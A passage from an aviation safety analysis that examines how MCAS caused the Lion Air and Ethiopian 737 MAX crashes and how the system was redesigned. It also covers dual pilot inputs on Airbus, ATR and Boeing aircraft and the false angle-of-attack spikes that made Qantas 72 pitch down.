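The pilot also trimmed more slowly than MCAS. The 737's trim motor has a fast rate for flaps out and a slow rate for flaps up. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, but it used the fast rate. On the Lion Air recording, MCAS moved the trim by about 0.25 units per second and the captain moved it back at about 0.2. (One unit on the cockpit scale is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.) The captain therefore needed about five seconds to undo four seconds of MCAS, and would have needed more than 12 to undo a full activation.

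Suppose the trim starts at 5.4 units, MCAS runs to its limit of 2.5 units each time, and the pilot trims back for three seconds after each activation, recovering 0.6 units. The trim is at 3.5 units after the first round and 1.6 after the second. The third activation takes it to zero, the nose-down end of the scale, about 42 seconds after the first began, even though no activation exceeded the 2.5-unit limit.

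Not touching the trim switch at all would have been better than this. MCAS would have moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees once and then stopped, because nothing would have reset it. The KNKT lists this as one of three ways to recover, along with trimming all the way back each time and using the cutout switches. But pilots normally respond to a heavy column by trimming, so a pilot would have to know how MCAS worked to think of leaving the switch alone.

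### Lion Air 610

The captain was flying. As the nose lifted at 2320:35 Universal Time (early morning in Jakarta), the stick shaker on his side began to vibrate his control column, warning of a stall, and it continued for most of the flight. The bad vane also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, which triggered messages that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. These warnings all began before MCAS activated.

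At 2322:33 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS activated for about 10 seconds, moving the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, but did not use the trim switch until MCAS had finished. He asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them disabled MCAS, though there is no sign on the recording that he knew it would. The airplane had lost about 600 feet of altitude.

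Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for a checklist. The captain had asked him for the first steps of the Airspeed Unreliable procedure, which pilots are supposed to know by heart, but he did not perform them. He did not find the right page until 2325:17, more than three and a half minutes after the request. The procedure then told the crew to compare airspeeds once the airplane was "in trim and stabilized", a condition that MCAS made impossible.

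The flaps went up again at 2325:27, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. It activated 21 times over the next five minutes or so. While the stick shaker vibrated, the captain trimmed back after every activation and usually got the trim above 5 units, which kept the airplane near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, neither pilot declared an emergency, and the controller, who did not know that the flight was in serious trouble, gave the crew a series of new headings.

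At 2330:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. He did not say that he had been trimming continually to keep the nose up. The KNKT could not establish why he left this out. He may not have realized how much he was trimming, he may have been too busy to explain, or he may have assumed that the first officer would trim without being told.

The first officer did trim, but not enough:

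| MCAS starts | MCAS trims nose-down for | Trim falls to (units) | First officer then trims nose-up for | Pull on his column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2331:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | not given |
| 2331:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two bursts | 65 |
| 2331:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 |
| 2331:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 |
| 2331:53 | until the recording ends | | | |

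The trim had been at 5.4 units when the first officer took over. Twice he said that the airplane was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller about altitude, replied, "it's ok". By 2331:46 the airplane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, well above the 75-pound limit that US regulations set for short-term, two-handed control forces, but he could not hold the nose up. The flight recorder stopped at 2331:54.

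The first officer contributed to the accident. His training records describe earlier trouble with aircraft handling and with finding the right checklist, and the captain had shown that trimming could keep the airplane level. But the captain's success depended on a second pilot being free to find the answer, and the first officer was reading a checklist for a different problem. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, an article from Cranfield University, writes that the Indonesian investigation concluded Boeing was the catalyst for a chain of events that also required other failures. The KNKT listed nine contributing factors.

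### The crew that landed

The aircraft had the same fault the evening before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, but landed safely. That crew also pulled on the column and trimmed against repeated activations. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they recognized that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. They later restored the power, saw the trim start moving nose-down again, and cut it out again. They left it off and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

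The captain recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light in the maintenance log, but not the stick shaker, the cutout switches or the hand trimming. Someone put the switches back to normal after landing, which removed the last clue for the engineer who worked on the aircraft overnight. He flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft.

After the accident, the FAA took the earlier flight as evidence that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose the failure and handle it using existing procedures. This evidence was weak, because only one of the two crews that had faced the failure survived. That crew needed minutes to diagnose it, while Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond within seconds.

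### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's assessment of a false MCAS activation rested on four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, from the flight path and the turning trim wheel.
- They could control the airplane with the column alone, without excessive force.
- They would promptly trim away the force on the column.
- They would carry out any procedure that they had learned by heart.

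FAA guidance for such assessments allowed about one second for a pilot to recognize a failure and three more to begin responding. Boeing's assumptions, which it used for all its airliners, were consistent with this guidance.

The Lion Air captain pulled on the column quickly enough, but he took 10 seconds to use the trim after the first activation and 8 after the second. The KNKT finds the delay understandable. Pilots had never heard of MCAS and were responding to a column that was getting heavier, and the first response to a heavy column is to pull harder. The assessment had treated pulling and trimming as a single prompt reaction.

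The simulator tests could not have revealed this because Boeing did not simulate a failed vane. To represent a false activation, it only moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The test pilots therefore faced a moving stabilizer on an airplane that was otherwise working normally, with no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings. On Lion Air 610, those warnings came first and pointed the crew to the wrong checklist.

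Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that the pilot would trim fully back each time. This was the main mistake, because the 2.5-degree limit holds only if the pilot does so. Otherwise, the activations add up until the column can no longer overcome MCAS.

The hazard rating also determined how much more analysis Boeing had to do. Boeing judged that pilots would cope with a false activation, so it rated the hazard "major", meaning that it would significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload. The next rating up, "hazardous", would have required Boeing to trace what each component failure could do and which combinations of failures could cause the hazard. In the KNKT's view, that work could have exposed the reliance on a single vane.

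In December 2018, investigators reproduced the failure in Boeing's engineering simulator, including the faulty angle-of-attack vane, the warnings and the Jakarta controller's calls. They found that the airplane was controllable as long as the pilot kept trimming. If the pilot trimmed only in short bursts, pulling back on the control column could not hold altitude. After two full activations of the automatic trim with no opposing trim from the pilot, one participant called the column "too heavy".

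### Ethiopian 302 and the manual trim wheel

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required crews who saw the same symptoms to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure, which relies on the cutout switches. The FAA meant this as a temporary measure while Boeing worked on the software. Because the directive did not change MCAS, the airplane's safety still depended on pilots recognizing the failure in time, which the Lion Air crew had not done.

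Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data showed that the flight resembled Lion Air's and wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that allowed MCAS to activate. Flight recorder data later confirmed the link. According to the FAA, both crews had been unable to manage the moving stabilizer together with the other effects of a single failed vane.

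The accidents also raised concerns about the trim wheel. The cutout switches stop MCAS by turning off the trim motor, but, as at Nagoya, the crew still has to move the stabilizer back. The pilots must do this by hand with the wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the airplane flies faster. An airplane that MCAS has pushed into a descent gains speed, so the longer the crew takes to use the switches, the less useful the wheel may be.

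The FAA required Boeing to analyze and test the forces on the manual trim wheel. Boeing checked its predictions in flight tests and used a mock-up to measure how much force pilots could apply to the wheel. The FAA accepted that the system met its requirements up to the maximum operating speed. That finding does not cover higher speeds, and the overspeed warning had sounded in the last seconds of Lion Air 610. The steps pilots must memorize from the revised checklist include controlling airspeed with the thrust levers, and the checklist notes that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn.

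### The new rules

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after a review of more than 20 months. The agency also drew on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, for which it had invited nine other aviation authorities to examine its certification of the MAX's flight controls. The redesign reversed the old assumption about pilots. Its main principle was that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

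Both computers now receive both vanes' readings. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System switch off until the end of the flight, and a light alerts the crew. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the vanes' normal tolerances and for uneven airflow around the nose. The 21-degree difference on Lion Air 610 was almost four times that limit. With only two vanes, the computers cannot determine which one is wrong, so they shut the function off. Losing MCAS is acceptable because an airliner hardly ever needs it.

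A second filter handles a reading that oscillates without moving far enough to trigger the first. The computer uses the middle value of the two current readings and its previous result. If the readings are 1 and 4 degrees and the previous result was 2, it uses 2, so a single vane jumping up and down has little effect.

MCAS compares the readings from the two vanes unless the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one vane's circuit, in which case MCAS uses the other vane alone. A second failure on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable, could then cause a false activation. The remaining rules limit the effect of such an activation.

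MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it cannot activate again until the angle has fallen well below that threshold. Using the trim switch no longer resets it. If the pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses and can then add only what remains of the original amount, up to 2.5 degrees in total. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS removes only the trim it has added since the pilot last trimmed, so it does not undo the pilot's correction. With a vane stuck at a high reading, as on Lion Air 610, MCAS would activate at most once.

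The last rule limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. The computer records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates and compares it with the current position. If the difference reaches a set value, MCAS and the Speed Trim System shut down for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the value so that the pilot can still hold the airplane level and maneuver with the column alone. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing described this as "a maximum limit that can be overridden with the control column". The FAA does not expect MCAS to reach this limit, because the other changes should stop it first.

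Pulling the column still does not stop MCAS. The new software continues to bypass the column cutout switch during an activation, because MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling up. After Nagoya, the A300 was modified so that a push on the column switches the autopilot off. That solution would not work for MCAS, which is designed to act against the pilot's input, so the only protection is to limit how far it can trim. Boeing made sure that the pilot could overcome it.

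During simulator tests for the redesign, the FAA and Boeing also found a very unlikely fault inside a flight control computer that could drive the stabilizer the wrong way, and that a pilot would have had to catch in time. The fault had nothing to do with the vanes, so fixing only the failure that caused the two accidents would have left it in place. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and can block them after one second of accumulated disagreement.

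Boeing and the FAA ran the new tests with two-pilot crews that included airline pilots, chosen to represent the range of people who would fly the MAX. Pilots must now learn about MCAS and complete a simulator session before flying the airplane. Boeing had added MCAS partly to avoid requiring simulator training.

An independent panel checked the redesign and found it safe, but four longer-term recommendations in its report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX Maneuvering* (2020), were still open when the MAX returned to service. One was for Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority, so that pilots facing several warnings at once would know which to deal with first. Another was to consider whether the checklist for a failed trim motor should include disconnecting the autothrottle. The other two concerned training, including whether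 pilots of all large airliners, not just 737s, should receive special instruction in how their trim systems work.

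## Air France 447 and other flights on which two pilots opposed each other

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In the last three minutes, its two co-pilots took control from each other and later moved their sticks at the same time.

### How an Airbus combines two sticks

An Airbus pilot flies with a small sidestick on the console beside the seat. The captain's and first officer's sticks are not mechanically linked, so when one pilot pulls back, the other stick stays still. Each stick sends its own electrical signal to the flight-control computers.

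According to the A320 manual, quoted in the report by Indonesia's KNKT (2015) on Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, the computers add the two pilots' sidestick signals unless one pilot has taken priority. The total is capped at one stick's full deflection, which is about 16 degrees in pitch.

In the AirAsia recording, the captain pushed 15 degrees forward while the first officer pulled 16 degrees back. The sum was 16 − 15 = 1 degree nose-up, so the aircraft responded almost as if nobody were touching the sticks, although both pilots were holding them nearly as far as they would go. With no stick input, the control law holds the present flight path, and two inputs that cancel each other out have the same effect.

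If both pilots want to raise the nose a little and each pulls 6 degrees, the sum is 12, twice what either intended. If each pulls 10, the sum is 20, which the computers cut to 16. Neither pilot feels any extra force in the stick. A pilot who sees the nose rise too fast may push to correct it, which opposes the other pilot's input.

To end this conflict, a pilot holds down the takeover button, which immediately deactivates the other stick. After 40 seconds, the pilot can release the button and keep priority. Because either pilot can reactivate a stick by briefly pressing the button on either side, the rule works well when a pilot has collapsed onto the stick but less well when that pilot wants to keep flying.

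Two kinds of alert go with the rule. When both sticks are more than 2 degrees from neutral, a green light comes on in front of each pilot and a voice says "dual input". When one pilot has taken priority, a red light comes on in front of the pilot whose stick is disabled. If the disabled stick is away from neutral, the pilot in control gets a green light, which warns that the stick's input would take effect if it were reactivated.

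### Air France 447

According to the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes after 2:00 Universal Time. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and the co-pilot in the left seat, who had more than twice as many flying hours, was monitoring.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers changed from normal law to alternate law, a fallback control law that does not prevent a stall. The right-seat co-pilot said he had the controls and pulled back, and the nose soon reached 11 degrees up. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The right-seat co-pilot made some nose-down inputs, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

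At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he pulled back again. The stabilizer followed, moving from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and stayed there for the rest of the flight. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

In the first contest for control, at 2:11:37, the left-seat co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, but without the callout that should go with it. The right-seat co-pilot took priority back almost immediately, also without a callout, and kept flying. Both used the takeover button, which worked as Airbus designed it.

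The captain returned about five seconds later. By then the angle of attack was passing 40 degrees and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. The airspeed readings became invalid, which silenced the stall warning. The right-seat co-pilot held his stick nose-up and fully left for about 30 seconds. When he did push forward, which was the correct response, the angle of attack fell, the readings became valid again, and the stall warning came back.

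At about 2:13:47 both pilots were moving their sticks. The right-seat co-pilot then said, "go ahead you have the controls". The aircraft hit the sea 41 seconds later with its nose still 16 degrees up.

The dual inputs had little to do with how the aircraft stalled. The BEA's history of the flight describes stick inputs only from the right seat until the takeover at 2:11:37, 46 seconds after the continuous stall warning began. The simultaneous inputs came two minutes after the takeover. The BEA's summary of the accident does not include dual inputs among its six events, which include the inconsistent airspeeds, the inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to diagnose the stall.

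The unlinked sticks may have mattered earlier, for a different reason. A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* believes that the Airbus arrangement was a major contributor, because one pilot can pull back without the other's stick moving. The BEA does cite the monitoring pilot's late recognition that the aircraft was leaving its flight path. He might have realized sooner why it was climbing if his stick had moved with the other pilot's. The "dual input" warning could not have helped with this, because it doesn't sound when only one pilot is pulling. But he did know that the aircraft was climbing, and said so well before the stall. He needed the other pilot to stop pulling, or needed to decide early to take over and hold the button down.

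### AirAsia 8501: "pull down"

On AirAsia 8501, the dual input began earlier in the stall and lasted longer. The A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet between Surabaya and Singapore on 28 December 2014 when a fault in the unit that limits rudder travel set off a caution for the fourth time. Three days before, the captain had watched an engineer on the ground reset circuit breakers to deal with the same fault. The KNKT concluded that the crew had probably done the same in flight. This cut power to both computers that control the rudder. The autopilot disconnected, the control law changed to alternate, and the rudder moved 2 degrees left.

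For nine seconds neither pilot touched a stick, and the aircraft rolled to 54 degrees of bank. Then the first officer, who was flying, pulled back as he tried to level the wings. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute.

The captain said "level" four times, which could have referred to the wings or the nose. From 2317:15 he repeatedly said "pull down". The KNKT points out that this phrase contradicts itself, since "pull" suggests nose-up. The first officer mostly responded by pulling harder, but after the stall warning at 2317:17 he eased the stick forward for a few seconds.

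The captain made two stick inputs of about two seconds each. From 2317:29 until the recording ended three minutes later, he and the first officer were both using their sticks, and the first officer mostly held his fully back. Neither heard the "dual input" voice warning because the "stall" warning had suppressed it.

At about 28,300 feet, the wings and nose were level but the angle of attack was 41 degrees. The captain's sidestick was 15 degrees forward and the first officer's was 16 degrees back, so their inputs nearly cancelled out. A pilot with sole control could have commanded the nose down, and the aircraft was still about two minutes from impact. All 162 people on board died.

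The captain pressed the takeover button twice, once for two seconds and once for five. The KNKT discounts these presses as too short, saying that a pilot must hold the button for at least 40 seconds to deactivate the other stick. This contradicts the manual quoted earlier in its report, under which a pilot already has priority while holding the button, and holding it for 40 seconds only latches that priority so that it remains after release. The captain probably had sole control for seven seconds in all, and lost it each time he let go. The presses are therefore better evidence of an attempted takeover than the KNKT allowed, although he never said "I have control".

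When the captain pushed his stick forward, the summing rule cancelled almost all of his command, but he may not have known how to recover. After his first nose-down commands his stick was mostly at neutral, and at 2319:08, with the aircraft still stalled, he was telling the first officer to "pull up". The KNKT thought that the pilots might not have recognized the stall, since they had trained for stalls only with the nose high.

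Afterwards the KNKT asked the airline to re-emphasize its procedure for taking over control. It also supported a BEA recommendation that pilots receive initial and recurrent training in taking over control of aircraft whose sticks are not coupled.

In a recent incident, two pilots resolved a dual input the way Airbus and the airlines intend. On 26 June 2025 a Jetstar A321 floated along the runway at Sydney and drifted left, and the captain told the first officer to go around. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026), the nose rose quickly and the captain instinctively moved the other stick, which set off the alert. No stall warning drowned it out. The captain pressed the takeover button and said "I have control", and the first officer took over the monitoring, so both pilots knew within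 moments who was flying. The handover interrupted the go-around procedure, and the crew retracted the first stage of flap after the landing gear instead of before it, but this did not affect the aircraft's performance.

### An ATR 72 with linked columns

Pilots can oppose each other without noticing even when their control columns move together, as they do in most older airliners. This happened on 20 February 2014 aboard an ATR 72 turboprop, VH-FVR, as it descended toward Sydney on a Virgin Australia flight from Canberra.

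A sudden drop in tailwind pushed the airspeed up toward its limit. The first officer, who was flying, reduced power and raised the nose. The captain also pulled on the column, without saying so. Australian Aviation, citing the ATSB's findings, reported that the first officer reversed his input about one second later, unaware that the captain was on the controls.

The ATR's two control columns are joined by a coupling that separates under enough opposing force, so that if one side jams, the other pilot can still fly. The BEA's *Dual inputs*, a review of several such events, puts the threshold at 50 to 55 decanewtons on each column, or about 112 to 124 pounds. Once separated, each column moves only the elevator on its own side of the tail, and the pilots cannot rejoin the columns in flight. If the pilots keep opposing each other, they move the two elevators in opposite directions.

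The forces damaged both the horizontal and the vertical stabilizer. A cabin crew member was seriously injured, and nobody discovered the damage for five days, according to FlightGlobal. The separation is meant to help a crew survive a jam, but here the pilots triggered it by opposing each other. The ATSB's *Interim report into pitch disconnect released* warned that at high energy the separation could cause catastrophic damage before a crew had time to react.

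In its 2019 final report, *In-flight upset, inadvertent pitch disconnect, and continued operation with serious damage*, the ATSB raised concerns about the feel of the controls. The link between the columns is flexible, so a pilot who pushes can feel the column move forward even while the other pilot is pulling. The effort feels unusual, but the ATSB argued that a pilot cannot tell from it that the other pilot is the cause. The aircraft also had no light or sound to alert the pilots to a dual input.

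ATR disagreed, saying that the monitoring pilot's column mirrors the other one, which gives a visual cue, and that a pilot who joins in will notice a heavier or lighter force than expected. The ATSB answered that it was concerned about moments when the pilots can no longer rely on sight or speech and have only touch left, such as on a dark night after the crew's coordination breaks down.

The ATSB and ATR also disagreed about handling. The ATSB calculated that the flexible link changes how the aircraft responds in pitch when both pilots use the controls, which could lead to an oscillation in which the pilots' corrections and the aircraft's responses sustain each other. ATR said that a dual input would also alter the response of an aircraft with a rigid link. It pointed out that VH-FVR had reached 3.34 g (3.34 times the normal force of gravity) before the columns separated, while both pilots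 were pulling the same way.

ATR is right about that part of the event. Two pilots pulling together can overload an aircraft however their controls are linked. Here the linkage added their forces mechanically, much as Airbus computers add the inputs from two sticks. But this does not explain what happened next, when the first officer pushed against the captain without knowing that the captain was also on the controls.

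Designers of large airliners assume that one pilot flies at a time, and ATR also argued in its defense that standard procedures rule out dual inputs. The ATSB used ATR's own data to show that dual inputs happen often enough that a system failure as frequent would be classed as "probable". In November 2024, the ATSB closed both recommendations to ATR as not addressed. ATR had revised its manuals and warned crews about opposing inputs, but did so before the final report, and the ATSB did not accept that better crew coordination would prevent such inputs.

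### The gap in the certification standard

The ATR met its design standard, JAR-25. The ATSB (2019) found that JAR-25 required the control system to be strong enough to withstand dual inputs, but did not require the manufacturer to consider how those inputs would affect control of the aircraft. The present European standard, CS-25, does not require this either.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, replied in September 2018 that training should come before any change to the standard. New rules on training pilots to prevent and recover from upsets were due to apply from April 2019, and EASA expected them to limit opposing inputs in stressful situations. The ATSB welcomed the training but said it did not address designs that are vulnerable when pilots still make dual inputs. The ATSB recommended that EASA review CS-25, and as of June 2026 it still listed the recommendation as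 open.

The ATSB has the stronger argument. In *Consideration of transient elevator deflections from a pitch disconnect*, it says that an aircraft's structure should tolerate foreseeable crew failures just as it tolerates foreseeable system failures. Manufacturers already have to consider an engine failing or a sensor giving false readings, and two pilots grabbing the controls in a gust is about as foreseeable.

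### A Boeing 777 at Paris, 2022

On 5 April 2022 an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris-Charles de Gaulle in cloud. The co-pilot, flying by hand, was surprised by the aircraft's bank and began a go-around. The BEA gives the bank as 6 degrees in one account and as about half a degree to the right in its *Other reports*, neither of which is an alarming angle.

The co-pilot's inputs raised the nose quickly, which surprised the captain, who pushed against them. The BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* records that both pilots were on the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, they opposed each other hard enough to separate the columns in pitch. The controls also separated briefly in roll two times. The crew regained control of the flight path and landed from a second approach, and nobody was hurt.

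The 777's columns disconnect from each other when the opposing forces differ by 23 kilograms (about 51 pounds) and reconnect automatically when the force drops. While they are disconnected, the computers position the elevators from the average of the two columns. When the pilots oppose each other, this is no better than adding their inputs, as Airbus does. If one column is 15 degrees forward and the other 16 degrees back, the average is half a degree nose-up. If one column were stuck at neutral, averaging would also halve the other pilot's command, whereas adding the inputs would not.

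| | Airbus A320, A330 | ATR 72 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the pilots' controls | None | Flexible | Linked |
| Opposing force that separates them | Not applicable | 50–55 daN on each column | 23 kg difference |
| Effect of opposed inputs once separate | Computers add them | Each pilot moves one elevator | Computers average them |
| Rejoin in flight | Not applicable | No | Yes, automatically |
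| Dual-input alert | Lights and voice | None | None |

The ATR does have a warning that its columns have separated, but by then the pilots have already been fighting.

FlightGlobal reported that after the incident, Air France gave its crews access to Boeing's documents on how the controls separate and added dual-input training across its whole fleet. Boeing revised its guidance to stress that pilots should always know who has control, and recommended that airlines standardize the handover.

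### Dual inputs that nobody reports

The day before the 777 incident, an Air Tahiti ATR 72 ran into wind shear while landing at Hiva Oa in French Polynesia. The captain intervened to avoid a hard touchdown, and both pilots stayed on the controls for about ten seconds, even after the captain said he was taking over. In its review, the BEA compares this incident with those involving VH-FVR and the 777. In all three cases, the captain had been monitoring and reacted instinctively to what looked like immediate danger. A spoken handover is easy to forget or miss then, and these aircraft had no other protection.

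The BEA also cites a 2006 Airbus analysis that sorts dual inputs by cause. Some are accidental touches of the stick that have little effect. Others are small "comfort" corrections by the monitoring pilot, which are usually harmless unless the flying pilot is surprised and counters them. Instinctive reactions to an unexpected event are larger and last longer.

Air France's flight data suggest that dual inputs are about as common on the Boeing 777 as on Airbus aircraft, although according to the BEA people in aviation long regarded them as a problem of independent sidesticks. After the Paris incident, the airline searched its recordings for moments when both pilots of a 777 applied force in pitch for more than a second. In 2022 it found 0.4 per 1,000 flights, or about one in 2,500, compared with 0.44 reported dual inputs per 1,000 flights on its Airbus fleet.

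The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from a search of recorded data and the other from reported occurrences. Most of the 777 events were brief interventions during takeoff or landing, and in five years of recordings Air France found no other case in which the controls separated. But the figures are not evidence that linked columns make dual inputs rare. The larger difference was in reporting, because an Airbus crew hears a voice announce the dual input and often files a report, while a 777 crew may not know that one occurred. The BEA thinks the industry probably underestimates how common the problem is.

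### The case for active sidesticks

An active sidestick has motors that make it move with the other pilot's stick, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. It would give a fly-by-wire aircraft some of what linked columns provide.

The best argument for active sticks concerns one pilot's mistake more than two pilots' opposition. The damage on Air France 447 came from one pilot holding his stick back, and an Airbus gives no alert for that. With active sticks, the monitoring pilot's stick would have moved too. Active sticks would also have kept giving this cue on AirAsia 8501, where the stall warning silenced the voice alert for dual inputs.

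However, a pilot can feel a linked stick move only while touching it. The captain at Nagoya, on an aircraft with conventional columns, was not holding his and took over too late. The force a pilot feels can also be ambiguous, as the ATSB found with the ATR, although a stiffer link would make it less so. Designers still have to let the sticks separate if one jams, so they must still decide what the aircraft should do when that happens. In Sampaio's simulator trials with linked helicopter sticks, low separation forces left pilots unsure whether the sticks were still connected.

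There is little evidence on how quickly pilots notice each other's inputs. The ATSB's conclusion about feel is based on a mathematical analysis of the ATR's linkage, and Air France's figures give the number of dual inputs but not how soon each pilot noticed them. Neither shows how many seconds sooner a pilot would notice a colleague's input by feeling it, or whether feeling it would still help in the noise and confusion of a real stall.

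The practical case for a dual-input alert is stronger, because it does not require new controls and the Sydney crew acted on one within moments. It would be most useful on aircraft with linked controls that lack one. On an Airbus, the more obvious weakness is that the spoken alert goes silent during a stall warning, when two frightened pilots are most likely to reach for their sticks.

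## Qantas 72 and the RAF Voyager: computers that may overrule the pilot

Two Airbus A330s dived suddenly while cruising. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, false sensor data caused the flight-control computers to push the nose down while the captain pulled back on his stick. In 2014, a camera held the captain's stick fully forward on an RAF Voyager, a military tanker and transport version of the A330, and the computers brought the aircraft out of the dive.

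Both aircraft had hard limits that the pilot could not exceed. If the computers calculated that the aircraft was already past one, they would move the elevator to bring it back, and the pilot could not prevent this.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in clear, smooth air, with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three air data inertial reference units, which send airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements to the flight-control computers. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of these units began sending brief false values, or spikes, at 0440:26 Universal Time. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The captain's airspeed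 and altitude readings were fluctuating, so he used the standby instruments and the first officer's display. At this point no message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

At 0442:27 the nose dropped. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft fell 150 feet in the roughly two seconds before it responded normally. The nose reached 8.4 degrees down, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The vertical acceleration reached −0.80 g, so anyone without a seat belt fell toward the ceiling almost as fast as a dropped object falls to the floor.

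The nose dropped again at 0445:08, to 3.5 degrees down, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The captain pulled back again, and at first the aircraft did not respond. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed at 0532. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

### How the false readings got through

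MCAS used one angle-of-attack vane at a time, but the A330's computers compared three readings, 25 times a second. If one unit's reading differed too much from the middle reading for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which one bad unit can hardly affect. For angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change. Airbus chose this method because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value would then be wrong too.

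A single bad value can distort an average, so Airbus added another filter. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using their last good result for 1.2 seconds. They then took one new average of sensors 1 and 2, without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump. A single short spike did no harm because it was over by then, but on Flight 72 a second spike was present when the computers took the unchecked average.

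Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation:

| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 (degrees) | Sensor 2 (degrees) | Value the computers used (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 seconds | Spikes, then returns to normal | 2.3 | 2.3, from memory |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6 | 2.3 | 26 |
| After about 1.6 seconds | Normal | 2.3 | Falls gradually from 26 |

The 26-degree value is roughly the average of 50.6 and 2.3. The limit on how fast the average could change was meant to reduce the effect of false readings, but it then prolonged the effect of this one by slowing the return to the true value.

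At an angle of attack of 26 degrees, the wing would have stalled, so two automatic functions responded. High-angle-of-attack protection moved the elevator 4 degrees nose-down. Another function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees. The captain's stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds during this pitch-down and about 2.8 seconds during the second, which involved at least four spikes.

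The computers' fault checks made the second pitch-down milder. Each computer has two channels that calculate the same commands from readings taken at slightly different moments. The spikes made the channels disagree, and one computer after another lost some of its functions. During the second pitch-down, the aircraft changed to alternate law, which has no high-angle-of-attack protection, so only the 6-degree function remained. That function still works in alternate law at high speed, so the crew had good reason to worry about a third pitch-down.

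### What testing had missed

Airbus had designed the faulty filter to fix an earlier problem. It had first given the A330 and the related four-engine A340 the same angle-of-attack algorithm as the smaller A320. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the computers could rely on an old value during a maneuver, so it required them to take a new value before starting another memory period, and this requirement let the second spike through.

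Airbus had foreseen the result but not this cause. Its safety assessment listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated it hazardous. The only cause it identified was two units sending false data at the same time, which Airbus calculated had a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a way it could fail.

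Flight 72 was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on these aircraft. That rate is about 36 times what Airbus had aimed for, although one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The ATSB found that the rate was within the range the certification rules allow for a hazardous failure, and thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse.

Airbus had limited the protections' authority near the ground. Below 500 feet, high-angle-of-attack protection acts only if the angle stays too high for two seconds. The computers reject a unit after one second of false readings, so spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection at that height. The 6-degree function works only above Mach 0.65, much faster than an airliner flies on approach. Airbus also simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, and the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilot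 did nothing.

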